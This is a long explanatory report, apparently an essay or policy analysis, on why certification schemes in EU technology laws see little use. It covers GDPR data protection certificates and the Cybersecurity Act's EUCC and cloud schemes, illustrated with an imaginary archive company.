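# Why certification schemes written into technology laws often go unused

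## How certification written into law is meant to work

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, service, process or firm meets set requirements. Public authorities rely on it for many everyday goods. In *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, described programmes in which private assessors check imported food, children's products, mobile phones and workplace electrical equipment against federal rules. Many newer technology laws provide for similar certificates for cloud services, smart devices or the handling of personal data.

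Certification schemes provided for in law often see little or no use. The scheme may never be set up, no certifier may be available, or hardly any firms may apply. A *dormant scheme* is one that a law or rule provides for but that has issued no certificates, or very few compared with the number of eligible firms or products.

### From the law to the customer

Tarn is an imaginary company in the European Union whose sixty staff run an online archive where town councils keep their records. In this example, the EU has just passed a law on the security of public archives. Most of the law sets out duties, and one short article adds that archive providers may obtain a certificate to show that they meet those duties.

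Tarn cannot apply on the day the law takes effect, because the law requires providers to keep records "adequately secure" and no auditor can test for that. Somebody first has to turn the phrase into criteria specifying which records the provider must encrypt, how fast it must restore them after a failure, and who may open them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, made the same point about data protection law in *Recommendations on European Data Protection Certification* (2017), which says that legal provisions need to be spelled out in more detail before anyone can certify against them.

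Criteria are one part of a *certification scheme*, the full set of rules for one kind of certificate. The scheme also sets the audit method, how long a certificate lasts, how the certifier monitors the holder and when it withdraws the certificate. Whoever develops and maintains these rules is the scheme's owner. According to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2012), the owner can be a government authority, a trade association, a certifier or a group of certifiers.

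The owner's choice between having auditors check that a measure exists and having them judge whether it is sufficient matters a good deal to Tarn. In ENISA's example of data retention, an auditor can ask whether a firm has a retention policy, or whether its measures are sufficient to reach a set goal, such as deleting every record on time. Checking for a policy might take an afternoon. Judging sufficiency requires people who understand archives, costs more, and leaves more room for two auditors to disagree.

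An authority then approves the criteria. Without this step, a trade association could set easy criteria for its own members. Approval also gives a private document official standing. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the approval may count as an administrative act that can be challenged in court.

Tarn now needs a *certification body*, or certifier, which audits applicants and issues certificates. The certifier in turn usually needs *accreditation*, the official finding that it is competent and independent enough to do the work. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which operates with the state's authority and not for profit. A would-be certifier applies to that body, which evaluates its competence for one specific activity, issues an accreditation certificate and then monitors the certifier.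 If the certifier loses its competence or seriously breaches its obligations, the accreditation body restricts, suspends or withdraws the accreditation.

The regulation also requires national accreditation bodies to be independent. They may not sell certification or consultancy or hold shares in a certifier, and the staff who assess a certifier may not decide whether to accredit it. The bodies evaluate one another. If a body passes, authorities across the EU must accept its accreditations and the certificates issued by the certifiers it has accredited, so a certificate from one country counts in another.

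ISO/IEC 17065 is a commonly used international standard for certifiers of products, processes and services, and much of it concerns impartiality. A certifier may not design, make, install or maintain what it certifies, and may not offer consultancy to its clients, so the auditor who examines Tarn cannot also have advised Tarn on how to pass. Certifiers must keep looking for threats to their impartiality, such as ownership ties, shared staff and commissions for bringing in new clients. The rules have to be this strict because certifiers can depend on the firms they assess for income. ACUS noted that regulated firms in the American programmes generally hire and pay their own assessors. The 2012 edition still applies. ISO confirmed it in 2024 but has marked it for revision, and DIN (2026), the German standards institute, opened the final draft of a new edition to public comment until 28 October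 2026.

Once an accredited certifier is operating, Tarn can apply. ISO sets the order of the steps: application, a check of the application, evaluation, review, decision, certificate, entry in a directory of certified products, and surveillance after certification. Tarn signs an enforceable contract. It must give the auditors access to its documents, premises, staff and subcontractors, keep a record of complaints, and promptly report any change that may affect its conformity. If it loses the certificate, it must stop advertising it. Several of these obligations, including the fees, don't affect how secure the archive is, but a firm will count them all when deciding whether to apply.

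The certificate's stated scope is the service, the scheme, and the dated version of the standard that the service meets. It covers Tarn's archive, not Tarn as a company. Tarn may also receive a mark for its website. *Label* is the wider term for any public mark on a product or service, whether based on certification, registration or the maker's own declaration.

A town clerk in another member state is buying an archive, and the tender requires a certificate from a particular certifier in the clerk's own country. EU procurement law requires the town to accept equivalent certificates from other accredited bodies too, as European Accreditation's *Directory of European legislations and EU schemes* (2025) records. The clerk could not audit an archive, but can rely on Tarn's certificate instead. All the earlier steps were meant to make that possible. Regulators can rely on certificates as well.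 A regulator who receives a complaint about Tarn might take the certificate as evidence in its favour and inspect an uncertified competitor first.

### Harmonised standards and notified bodies

EU product law, which covers medical devices and now AI systems, achieves the same result in a somewhat different way. Under its common framework, which dates from 2008, a maker goes through *conformity assessment*, which is any procedure, carried out by the maker or an outside body, to show that a product meets the legal requirements. Most of the technical detail is in *harmonised standards*, which European standardisation bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

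Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, whoever follows it gains a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume the product complies unless someone shows otherwise. In a routine example, the certifier UL Solutions reported in *EU Adopts New Implementing Decision on Product Safety Standards* (2026) that the Commission published references to new and revised standards for consumer products, including gymnastic equipment, in April 2026. Makers who apply those standards now have this presumption under the EU's general product safety rules.

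For some products, the maker's own assessment is not enough and a *notified body* must be involved. This is a certifier that a member state has designated to carry out assessments under a particular EU law. The state's authority notifies the Commission and the other member states through NANDO, an online system that publicly lists all such bodies, as the EU's railway agency explains in *Notification*. States do not always have to use accreditation to establish a notified body's competence. European Accreditation classes it as voluntary under both the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, and the AI Act. A state that does not use it must send the Commission and the other states documentary evidence of the body's competence.

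The route depends on standards being ready in time, and they are often late. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, attributes the delays to slow drafting, made worse by court judgments that raised the legal status of harmonised standards and so meant they had to be drafted with more care. The usual fallback is for the Commission to adopt *common specifications*, its own technical rules that manufacturers can follow instead. Industry groups dislike this because they want industry to keep drafting the standards. A political deal of 9 June 2026 on two packages of product laws gave the Commission this power, but it may bypass the standardisation bodies only as a last resort, and the power lapses after 48 months. Under its work programme, the Commission was due to propose reforms to the whole framework in the third quarter of 2026.

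### Why legislators choose certification

The legislature could have told the archive regulator to inspect Tarn directly, but the regulator would have needed inspectors who understand archives and a budget for them. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (2014), law professor McAllister's study of eight outside-verification programmes at six US federal agencies, links the appeal of private verifiers to thin agency resources and the difficulty of monitoring compliance reliably. Private bodies can bring expertise that the agency lacks, and the inspected firms pay for the work. Congress ordered outside verification in four of the eight programmes. Agencies can also set up such programmes under their existing powers, as ACUS pointed out.

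Second, certification helps buyers tell careful providers from careless ones, which is hard without some outside signal. The town clerk, for instance, cannot see how Tarn stores records. Third, certification makes compliance easier to prove. A firm can give the regulator its certificate and the audit file behind it instead of assembling the evidence from scratch.

The law therefore depends on people whom the legislature does not employ. A regulator can send its own staff to inspect an archive, but it cannot as easily send a private auditor into a market that looks unprofitable or make Tarn want an optional certificate. McAllister recommends that agencies planning an optional programme first evaluate the incentives for using it.

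### How much force a certificate has

Whether Tarn applies depends heavily on the legal consequences of certification. Certification is compulsory if a firm may not sell or operate without it, and voluntary otherwise. Compulsory certification was rare in EU law by ENISA's 2017 count. ENISA's example was the safety certificate that a railway company must obtain from a public authority before running trains on the network.

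A maker may be able to award a compulsory mark to its own product. The best-known example is the CE marking on toys and electrical goods. Under the European Union regulation, only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix the mark, and by doing so the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's conformity. ENISA therefore treats the CE marking as a self-declaration and not as certification, even though some products need a notified body's assessment before they can carry it. A high count of labelled products may therefore reflect only their makers' own declarations.

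Certificates also differ in legal effect. The law may attach a presumption of conformity, a *safe harbour* (a rule that shields whoever meets stated conditions from some or all liability), or neither. A GDPR certificate, for instance, does not change the holder's legal responsibility and serves only as one piece of evidence of compliance. Suppose a regulator doubts Tarn's encryption. If the certificate brings a presumption, the regulator has to show the fault. If it brings none, the regulator weighs the certificate along with Tarn's other documents, even though Tarn paid the auditor the same fee.

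### What "unused" can mean

The chain from law to customer can break at several points, and "unused" covers four quite different conditions.

| Condition | What Tarn finds | What an outsider can count |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme adopted | The law provides for a certificate, but nobody has written the rules or no authority has approved them | Approved schemes |
| A scheme without certifiers | The rules are in force, but no body has the accreditation or designation to audit against them | Authorised certifiers |
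| Certifiers with few applicants | Tarn could apply and, like most of its competitors, does not | Certificates issued, against the number eligible |
| Certificates on which nobody relies | Tarn has a certificate, but the clerk never asks for it and the regulator gives it no weight | Tenders, purchases and regulatory decisions that turn on a certificate |

A register with no certificates is consistent with any of the first three rows, which need very different remedies. Publicity, for example, does not help a scheme that has no certifiers. One condition can also hide another. While no scheme exists, nobody can observe whether firms would apply, so fixing the approval procedure may only reveal a lack of demand.

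A lack of reliance on certificates is the hardest condition to detect, because registers record certificates but not the customers who read them. It can also reduce applications. If Tarn expects the clerk to ignore the certificate, it will not apply, and what looks like a shortage of applicants is really a shortage of interested buyers. Whether uptake is low also depends on how many firms could be certified. Fifty certificates would be a lot among sixty archive providers but very few among all the firms that handle personal data. In a compulsory scheme, a shortage of certifiers produces a queue, as medical device makers in the EU discovered, whereas in a voluntary scheme it would leave the register empty.

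The six regimes compared here are data protection, EU cybersecurity, smart-device labels, data-sharing labels, medical devices and electronic health records. They include successes as well as dormant schemes, because failures alone cannot show what causes failure. If every dormant scheme had a slow approval procedure, slow approval would look like the cause until someone found a thriving scheme that had been just as slow. In the electronic health records regime, American firms did seek certificates. Medical devices are included because certification is compulsory for many of them, so trouble in that regime is more likely to lie with the certifiers or the rules than with demand. The six regimes differ in too many ways to establish what causes failure, but comparing them can rule out any explanation that fits the successes as well as it fits the failures.

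## The GDPR's data protection certificates

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle personal data in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the European Union (EU), Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Articles 42 and 43 provide for voluntary certificates, but regulators approved no scheme until 2022. At least ten schemes now exist. Uptake appears to be small, though there is no official figure.

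### Who writes and approves the criteria

Under Article 42, *Certification*, a certificate covers a processing operation, such as running a payroll or storing patients' files. The applicant can be a *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, or a *processor*, a firm that handles data on a controller's behalf. Kamara points out in *4 GDPR-certification myths dispelled* that a product, a computer system or a person cannot be certified, although auditors will examine the systems that the operation uses. Tarn, the imaginary archive company, could certify its storage of council records, but that certificate would not cover how it handles its own staff files.

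Anyone may draft the criteria. Luxembourg's data protection regulator wrote its own, while an accounting firm wrote criteria in Austria and a cloud-computing association did so in Germany. The drafter submits the criteria to the national regulator. If the regulator wants to approve them, it sends a draft decision to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national regulators sit together, for an opinion. This step is meant to stop one country from approving much weaker criteria than its neighbours. The regulator then makes the final decision, and if it approves the criteria, the scheme can operate in that country.

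A scheme owner can also seek a Europe-wide certificate, called a European Data Protection Seal, whose criteria the Board itself approves. According to *GDPR Certification*, a leaflet from the Luxembourg regulator, CNPD, a certifier accredited in any one member state can issue the seal, and the whole EEA recognises it.

A regulator must submit its requirements for accrediting certifiers before it may send certification criteria to the European Data Protection Board. Until it does, it cannot approve any scheme, however good the criteria.

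### Accreditation and the audit

Article 42 allows regulators to issue certificates themselves, but private certifiers usually do so, and Article 43 requires them to be accredited. *Data Protection Certification Mechanisms* (Kamara, Leenes and colleagues, 2019), a study for the European Commission, describes different ways member states can organise accreditation. The data protection regulator can accredit certifiers, or the national accreditation body, which also accredits certifiers of toys and machinery, can do it with the regulator's support. Some states may involve both.

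When the accreditation body accredits certifiers, it applies ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for certifiers, and additional requirements set by the regulator. Kamara and colleagues asked regulators and accreditation bodies what those requirements should contain, and the answers concerned knowledge of data protection, auditing skill, and integrity. The researchers kept knowledge and skill separate because a lawyer who knows the GDPR well may not know how to run an audit or where to look for evidence. They also noted that the law leaves unclear whether ISO/IEC 17065 binds a regulator that accredits alone, and whether one country must accept an accreditation granted by another country's regulator. Another problem they listed is that a regulator that both accredits certifiers and issues certificates would compete with the firms it supervises.

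Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, wrote and approved the criteria of the national certification scheme and accredits the certifiers, but it neither issues certificates nor sets prices. The scheme, GDPR-CARPA (short for "GDPR-Certified Assurance Report-based Processing Activities"), builds on ISAE 3000, a standard that accountants use when they give assurance on something other than financial accounts.

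Much of what the auditor checks under GDPR-CARPA is procedural. The article *Certification as guidance for data protection by design* (2023) gives examples. The applicant needs written policies on building data protection into its services. It must train every employee and outside worker at least once a year, record attendance, and assess each year whether staff are competent for their roles.

A certificate lasts three years at most, and the certifier can renew it under the same conditions. Certifiers set their own fees, which depend on the organisation's size, the complexity of the processing and the certificate's scope.

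### From 2016 to 2026

The Commission asked for a study of GDPR certification in February 2017, fifteen months before the law applied, according to *EC study on Article 42/43 GDPR*, a set of slides from the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology and Society, which led the work. In February 2018 the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, published draft guidance on accreditation without the annex meant to contain the criteria. The EDPB's final guidance on certification and accreditation did not come out until June 2019, more than a year after organisations had to comply with the GDPR.

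Kamara attributed much of the delay to uncertainty in the GDPR's text, which, for example, uses the words "seals" and "marks" without explaining the difference. European data protection regulators were also new to certification and lacked expertise in it. Almost three more years passed before a scheme completed the procedure.

In February 2022 the Board gave its first opinion on national certification criteria, those of GDPR-CARPA. Its chair, Andrea Jelinek, called the opinion "an important step towards greater GDPR compliance", as EFDPO's *EDPB adopts first opinion on certification criteria* (2022) reported. The CNPD adopted the criteria that May. On 10 October 2022 the Board approved Europrivacy, developed by the European Centre for Certification and Privacy in Luxembourg, as the first European Data Protection Seal. Only controllers and processors inside the EEA could apply for it. In September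 2023 the Board issued an opinion on a Dutch scheme from the firm Brand Compliance for national use, and in December 2024 it approved the scheme as a European seal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Brand Compliance as European Data Protection Seal*.

The pace has since picked up. The EDPB's *Certification*, a list of the Board's documents, contains eight opinions on certification criteria that the Board issued between December 2024 and April 2026. They cover schemes from Germany, France, Austria and Greece, as well as the Dutch seal and a new version of Europrivacy.

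In April 2026 the Board issued two opinions that expanded the use of Europrivacy certificates. Opinion 14/2026 approved general criteria and opened the seal to companies outside Europe that the GDPR covers because they sell to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour. Opinion 15/2026 approved separate criteria for organisations abroad that receive personal data from Europe. These were the first criteria the Board had approved as a tool for such transfers, according to *EDPB Approves First European Data Protection Seals for GDPR Compliance*, a note by the law firm Pearl Cohen.

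The final stage was quick. The Luxembourg regulator submitted the transfer criteria on 29 January 2026, and the file was complete on 31 March, according to PPC Land's *Europrivacy gets EU seal of approval as a data transfer tool* (2026). The Board adopted its opinion on 15 April, eleven weeks after the submission. This was an easy case, though, because the Board already knew the scheme being revised. The Dutch criteria took about fifteen months to go from a national opinion to a European one. Most of the delay came before any file reached the Board, while the regulators wrote their guidance and the scheme owners revised their drafts.

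### What exists in late 2026

The European Data Protection Board keeps the official list, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, as Article 42 requires. In August 2026 it had 17 entries. At least two are regulators' accreditation requirements, and several others are successive versions of the same scheme, including three of Europrivacy. Counting each scheme once leaves ten, from five of the EU's 27 member states.

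| Scheme | Country | Who can apply | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europrivacy | Luxembourg | Controllers and processors, some of them outside the EEA; separate criteria for data importers | European seal |
| BC 5701 (Brand Compliance) | Netherlands | Controllers and processors | European seal |
| EuroPriSe | Germany | Processors | European seal |
| GDPR-CARPA | Luxembourg | Controllers and processors, with exclusions | National |
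| AUDITOR | Germany | Cloud service providers | National |
| Trusted Site Data Privacy | Germany | Controllers and processors | National |
| DSGVO – information privacy standard | Germany | Controllers and processors | National |
| DSGVO-zt | Austria | Controllers | National |
| BDO Austria | Austria | Controllers and processors | National |
| Lexing | France | Controllers | National |

A Greek scheme, on which the European Data Protection Board gave its opinion in December 2025, would bring the total to eleven. Most member states have no scheme of their own, but firms there can apply for one of the European seals if they find a certifier.

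Some of the schemes cover less than they appear to. GDPR-CARPA excludes processing aimed at children under 16, operations that two or more controllers run jointly, and most processing of data on criminal convictions. It also excludes any organisation that has not formally appointed a data protection officer. The GDPR requires only certain organisations to have one, so many small firms would have to appoint an officer before they could apply, although Article 42 requires the authorities to take small firms' needs into account.

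There is no comparable list of certifiers or certificates. Article 42 requires the Board to collect the schemes, seals and marks, but does not mention the organisations that hold them. Individual regulators fill part of the gap. The CNPD, for instance, publishes the names of the certifiers it has accredited. Certifiers that follow ISO/IEC 17065 also keep directories of what they have certified. To get a European total, an outsider would have to find every accredited certifier under ten or more schemes, add up the directories and remove expired certificates. The Commission has not published a total either. In its 2024 report on the GDPR, it counted two EU-wide and six national approved codes of conduct, the other voluntary compliance tool, but gave no number for certificates.

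Almost any organisation that keeps records on staff or customers is a controller and could apply for a certificate. The EU has more than 25 million businesses, so even 10,000 certificates, a generous guess, would cover at most one business in 2,500.

That comparison is a little unfair to the scheme, because a bakery with a customer mailing list has no reason to pay for an audit. A fairer comparison is with firms that handle other companies' data for a living, such as cloud providers and payroll services, because their customers must check that they are reliable. No official source gives certificates as a share of that smaller group. Lachaud, in the doctoral thesis *What could be the contribution of certification to data protection*, found no reliable way yet to assess what certification contributes.

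### What a certificate is worth in law

The GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that they follow it, and a certificate can serve as part of that proof, for example when a regulator investigates a data breach. A processor can also show its certificate to a customer that needs evidence of its reliability. However, a certificate does not give its holder a presumption of conformity. Kamara calls the belief that "certified" means "compliant" a common misconception and describes a certificate as a sign that an organisation has its "house in order".

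A certificate can also affect fines, because Article 83 requires regulators to consider an approved certification when they decide whether to fine an organisation and how much. *Certification as guidance for data protection by design* describes the GDPR as rewarding certified controllers with lower fines. The CNPD says more cautiously in its leaflet that a certificate can reduce the severity of a sanction if the organisation can show concretely what measures it has taken. An organisation without a certificate can present the same measures and ask for the same leniency, so the certificate itself may make only a modest difference.

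Article 42(4) limits these benefits by leaving the holder's responsibility and the regulators' powers unchanged. According to *Governing the shadow of hierarchy*, a study of GDPR codes and certificates, a regulator can demand a higher standard than the one an organisation has demonstrated.

The 2023 article on data protection by design gives a more optimistic account. It argues that official approval of the criteria creates *legitimate expectations*, a principle of EU law under which authorities must honour the assurances they have given. A firm that follows an approved safeguard could then expect regulators to accept it. Courts might agree, but this would do little for the certification business, since anyone who follows the published criteria would benefit without paying for an audit. Approved criteria may well help firms that never apply for a certificate, and those firms would not appear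 in any register of certificates.

A certificate's obligations are more certain than its benefits. The holder's contract with the certifier requires it to keep meeting the criteria for as long as the certificate is valid, on top of its duties under the GDPR. Tarn could breach that contract by missing a training session, even if no regulator would have fined it for doing so.

### Transfers abroad and the 2018 warning

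A certificate does much more when a company wants to send personal data to a country whose laws do not protect it adequately. The GDPR requires a safeguard from a fixed list for these transfers, and an approved certificate is on the list. The foreign recipient, known as the *data importer*, obtains the certificate and makes a binding commitment to apply the safeguards, including the rights of the people concerned. The European exporter can then send the data without asking a regulator for permission. If Tarn hired a help desk in India, the Indian firm would hold the certificate and Tarn would rely on it.

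Civil-society groups saw a danger in this before the GDPR applied. Inside Europe, a certificate is one element of proof, and regulators can look beyond it. In *Are GDPR certification schemes the next data transfer disaster?* (2018), written for the digital-rights network EDRi, Douwe Korff of the Foundation for Information Policy Research argued that a certificate for transfers is conclusive, because it supplies the required safeguard by itself. A weak certificate would therefore let data flow to places where nobody protects it.

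Korff thought the certificates were likely to be weak. Member states could leave accreditation to national accreditation bodies, which would put the issuers of certificates two steps away from the data protection regulator. Those bodies normally deal with certifiers of products such as toys and medical devices, and Korff considered them unsuited to a scheme that protects fundamental rights. Countries that Korff considered lax in enforcement, including the United Kingdom and Ireland, might end up with low standards. The 2018 draft guidance did not reassure Korff because its annex of criteria was missing. Korff compared the likely result with Safe Harbor and its successor, Privacy Shield, which were arrangements for transferring data to the United States. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020.

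In a letter to the regulators, Korff asked them to ensure certification "at the highest level", to move quickly towards a Europe-wide scheme, and to require organisations that transfer data abroad to use that scheme instead of national certificates.

Industry drew the opposite conclusion from the same legal rule. DIGITALEUROPE (2018), a trade association for technology companies, told the Board that data transfers outside the EU would be an important reason for firms to apply, and wanted the guidelines to cover them. DIGITALEUROPE (2022) argued that certificates would give companies another way to protect transfers after court rulings had unsettled the existing ones. In its survey on transfer contracts, only about 9 per cent of companies based in Europe sent no data outside the EU.

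The Board's approach answers part of Korff's case. It dealt with transfers in separate guidelines, which were still in preparation in 2020, according to the British law firm EM Law (2020). It eventually approved a scheme for transfers at European level, with criteria specific to importers. Korff's article also gives little weight to the GDPR's requirement that a regulator or the Board approve both the certification criteria and the rules for accrediting certifiers. However, Kamara and colleagues found some support for Korff's worry. They concluded that the main existing certificate for international transfers, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, did not fully match the GDPR's conditions in its criteria and its arrangements for redress. Korff's fear would have been justified if the Board had simply accepted certificates already on the market.

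Good criteria do not guarantee strict audits, and countries still accredit certifiers differently. The European Data Protection Board cannot make exporters use the European scheme, because Article 42 keeps certification voluntary. Nobody can judge the quality of transfer certificates until several exist and a regulator has examined some.

This caution delayed certificates for data transfers, which were purely theoretical until April 2026, according to InfoLawGroup's *Europe Just Activated a New Tool for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2026). Most transfers to countries without an EU finding of adequate protection now rest on *standard contractual clauses*, ready-made terms from the Commission that the exporter and importer sign without an auditor or a certifier's fee. Europrivacy's *Why should non-European DPOs and companies consider a GDPR certification?* (2026) argues for switching because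 a certificate rests on an independent audit rather than on promises to comply. Although Europrivacy promotes the scheme, its point about protection is fair. But an exporter whose signed clauses already satisfy the law has little reason to switch.

### What firms told the Commission's researchers

The study that Kamara and colleagues completed in February 2019 is still the most detailed evidence on demand. Tilburg University ran it for the Commission with TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and the firm CIVIC Consulting. The team identified 117 certification schemes related to privacy or security, in Europe and abroad, and analysed 15 closely. They also held workshops and received 82 responses to a questionnaire sent to selected companies, industry associations, standards bodies and certifiers.

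Of the firms that answered, 10 per cent of the small and medium-sized ones and 38 per cent of the large ones already held a certificate related to privacy or data protection. No GDPR scheme existed at the time, so the figures measure demand for similar products. The researchers warned that the sample was too small to represent the whole field and presented the answers as illustrations. Firms that already care about privacy may also have been more willing to answer, which would make the percentages too high.

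Respondents without a certificate cited prohibitive costs and a lack of information and staff. Others saw no legal or market requirement, expected no measurable gain in public goodwill, or reported that customers had not asked for a certificate. The vast majority of firms had not decided whether to seek one in the near future. The researchers explained that a firm may spend more on bringing its procedures up to the criteria than on the audit.

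Of the 15 schemes, only Japan's PrivacyMark was in wide use, and each of the others had fewer than 100 adopters. The researchers had preferred mature schemes with some success, so a random sample of the 117 might have shown even lower adoption.

They concluded that data protection certification was unlikely to develop unless customers or authorities required it or businesses gained something tangible from it. The possible measures they discussed included subsidies, tax incentives, public procurement and clearer information from regulators. They also recommended that certifiers publish their pricing policies and adapt prices to the applicant's size and the risk of the processing. Large firms rated recognition across borders as very relevant, yet seven of the ten schemes on the register are still national.

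### Late or unwanted

In its first review of the GDPR, in June 2020, the European Commission described certification as a potentially useful instrument that could increase legal certainty, and expected the Board's guidelines to support the development of schemes. In its second review, in July 2024, it reported that businesses found certification was "not widely used because the process for development is slow and complex". The Commission told regulators to give clearer timelines for reviewing and approving schemes. The Board had promised in its strategy for 2024 to 2027 to explain certification to the groups that might use it.

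The authorities thus regard certification as useful but late, and they have begun promoting it. In its two-page factsheet *GDPR certification* (August 2026), the EDPB tells organisations that a certificate will build trust with customers, make compliance easier and help show due diligence after a breach. The factsheet lists what the fees cover but does not indicate how much a certificate might cost. Luxembourg's data protection commissioner, Alain Herrmann, has urged decision-makers to certify, in an article that the accounting firm Grant Thornton published through Delano, a Luxembourg business magazine. Europrivacy's press release about the April 2026 opinions quotes the EDPB's current chair, Anu Talus, who expects certification criteria to "play an important role in supporting GDPR compliance".

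Much of the record supports the regulators. No organisation could have obtained a certificate before 2022, so demand cannot be judged from the six years after the law's adoption. Most of the schemes on the register were approved only recently, and the strongest legal benefit, the transfer route, has been available for only a few months.

Delay is a weaker explanation for low uptake since 2022. Luxembourg has had both a national and a European scheme for four years. The reasons firms gave in the 2019 survey, chiefly cost and lack of customer demand, would remain even if approval were instant. The businesses behind the Commission's 2024 finding did blame slow development, but those who respond to GDPR consultations tend to be interested in its tools, and a firm that has never considered applying has no opinion on how long approval takes. The delay is well documented, but the claim that it held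 back existing demand rests mainly on the hopes of those who run or promote the schemes.

International data transfers will provide the best test of demand for certificates, because a certificate gives an exporter a legal basis for sending data, which is more useful than having a regulator count it in the exporter's favour. If importers still prefer the standard contractual clauses after the Europrivacy criteria have been available for two or three years, slow approval will no longer explain why. Measuring this will require a count of certificates, and the Board could start one by asking accredited certifiers for their directories.

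## The EU Cybersecurity Act: one scheme adopted in five years

The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act created a second certification system, far more centralised than the GDPR's. It covers digital products, services and processes, and a later amendment added managed security services, in which an outside firm runs an organisation's cyber defences. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. Anyone may draft criteria under the GDPR, but only the EU's institutions can produce a scheme under the Cybersecurity Act, so a firm that wants a certificate has to wait for them to do so.

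Before the Act, manufacturers often had to certify the same product separately in several countries. Certifying a smart electricity meter in three countries cost around €1 million, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2026), which draws on estimates from 2017. Compliance made up between 2 and 10 per cent of cloud providers' annual expenditure. The Commission expected European schemes, once adopted, to cut certification costs for smart meters by up to 80 per cent and to save public bodies €1.1 billion a year on cloud services.

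### From request to certificate

A scheme begins with a request, normally from the Commission. The EU agency ENISA then drafts a *candidate scheme* with help from an expert working group. The national certification authorities, which meet in the European Cybersecurity Certification Group (ECCG), give an opinion on it. The Commission then rewrites the draft as an *implementing act*, a binding text that fills in the details of a law, and a committee of member state representatives votes on it. Certifiers can be accredited and firms can apply only after these steps.

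Tarn, the archive company, would be an obvious user of a cloud scheme. The Act provides for three assurance levels: basic, substantial and high. A certificate at the high level should show that a service can withstand skilled attackers with significant resources.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) acknowledges that the procedure includes no development plan or timetable for a scheme. Responsibility is also divided. ENISA drafts the scheme but cannot adopt it. Member states advise on the draft and later vote on the legal text, so a government that dislikes a scheme has two chances to delay it.

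### What the Commission found in 2026

Nearly five years after the Act took effect, the Commission had adopted one of the five schemes it had requested, the EUCC, which certifies the security of digital products. The EUCC took 57 months according to the Commission's *Evaluation of the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA)* (2026), or 55 according to the accompanying staff document. It was still the only adopted scheme when the Commission published the evaluation and proposed a replacement law in January 2026, six and a half years after the Act took effect.

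The evidence comes from two rounds of consultation described in the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026). The 2023 round included 65 interviews, 13 of them mainly about certification, and a survey with 209 responses, 70 of them about certification. Two workshops and a public consultation covered the same questions. In 2025 the Commission received 184 written contributions and 193 replies to a new public consultation, interviewed officials, and sent questionnaires to members of the ECCG.

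Over 70 per cent of respondents to the 2025 consultation were dissatisfied with how long it takes to develop and adopt schemes. The figure was 80 per cent among large companies and 78 per cent among small ones. Only 79 of the 193 respondents were businesses, and all of them had chosen to take part, so the results are weak evidence about firms with no interest in certification. The delay itself is documented independently of the survey.

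The Commission compares the 57 months with a market norm of two to two and a half years, but that norm is less firm than it appears because it comes from national experts in the ECCG and from ENISA staff. Counting one adopted scheme out of five requests is also slightly unfair, because the requests for identity wallets and managed security services are based on legislation adopted in 2024. The Commission has met one of the three older requests, and all three would be late even by a norm of four years.

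The Act also required a published plan of priorities, the Union Rolling Work Programme, to show firms and certifiers which schemes were coming. It appeared in 2024, almost four years late, partly because any product scheme now had to fit the new Cyber Resilience Act. In the meantime, certifiers had little information to help them decide whether to hire and train auditors for future schemes. The European Commission concluded that businesses could not treat certification as a viable opportunity.

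The evaluation contains much less information about demand for certification. The European Commission's staff reported gaps in the data on the uptake and effects of schemes, and considered it too early to identify the costs and benefits of complying with one.

### The scheme that got through

The EUCC builds on the Common Criteria, an international standard that laboratories use to test the security of products such as smart cards and chips. Twelve member states and Norway already recognised one another's Common Criteria certificates for some products, under an agreement known as SOG-IS. ENISA therefore started with existing criteria, laboratories and customers. The EUCC also avoided the dispute over foreign suppliers that stopped the cloud scheme.

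The one adopted scheme still took almost five years. Stakeholders told the evaluators that turning an existing international arrangement into EU law was difficult. The pandemic moved meetings online and slowed the drafting. ENISA struggled to retain specialists, and resources varied widely between countries. One member state had seven times as many staff as another for similar certification work. The Act also contained no procedure for maintaining a scheme, a gap that became obvious once the first one was adopted. These ordinary administrative problems suggest that even a politically uncontroversial scheme would miss the two-and-a-half-year norm.

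The EUCC has applied since February 2025, and by January 2026 more than 20 accredited bodies were available to test or certify products under it. The European Commission calls this "solid uptake", but says only that there are "multiple" certificates. The accredited bodies evidently expect business, but it is unclear how much of it is new, because Europe already had 44 per cent of the world's Common Criteria assessment bodies and many customers presumably moved over from the older arrangement. It would be useful to compare the number of EUCC certificates with the number that national bodies used to issue each year.

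Even so, the EUCC has rules in force and certifiers in place, the first two requirements that dormant schemes fail to meet, and it has at least some applicants. Demand may grow if, as the Commission expects, certified products are presumed to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act.

### How the cloud scheme became a dispute about foreign control

The European Cloud Certification Scheme (EUCS) was supposed to give cloud providers one certificate for the whole EU. A customer renting storage from a large provider could check the certificate instead of trying to audit a data centre. The Commission requested the scheme in 2019, and ENISA published a draft at the end of 2020. Most of the draft covered standard information security topics, such as access control, encryption and incident handling.

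The cloud scheme ran into trouble over the risk that a foreign state will use its power over a supplier to obtain data or disrupt a service, which the Commission calls a *non-technical risk*. Non-European companies dominate the EU cloud market, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to demand data from providers under US jurisdiction even when the data is stored in Europe. A provider could pass every technical test and still receive such an order. Some governments wanted the scheme to address this risk, at least at its highest level, by requiring providers to keep data in the EU and be free from foreign control.

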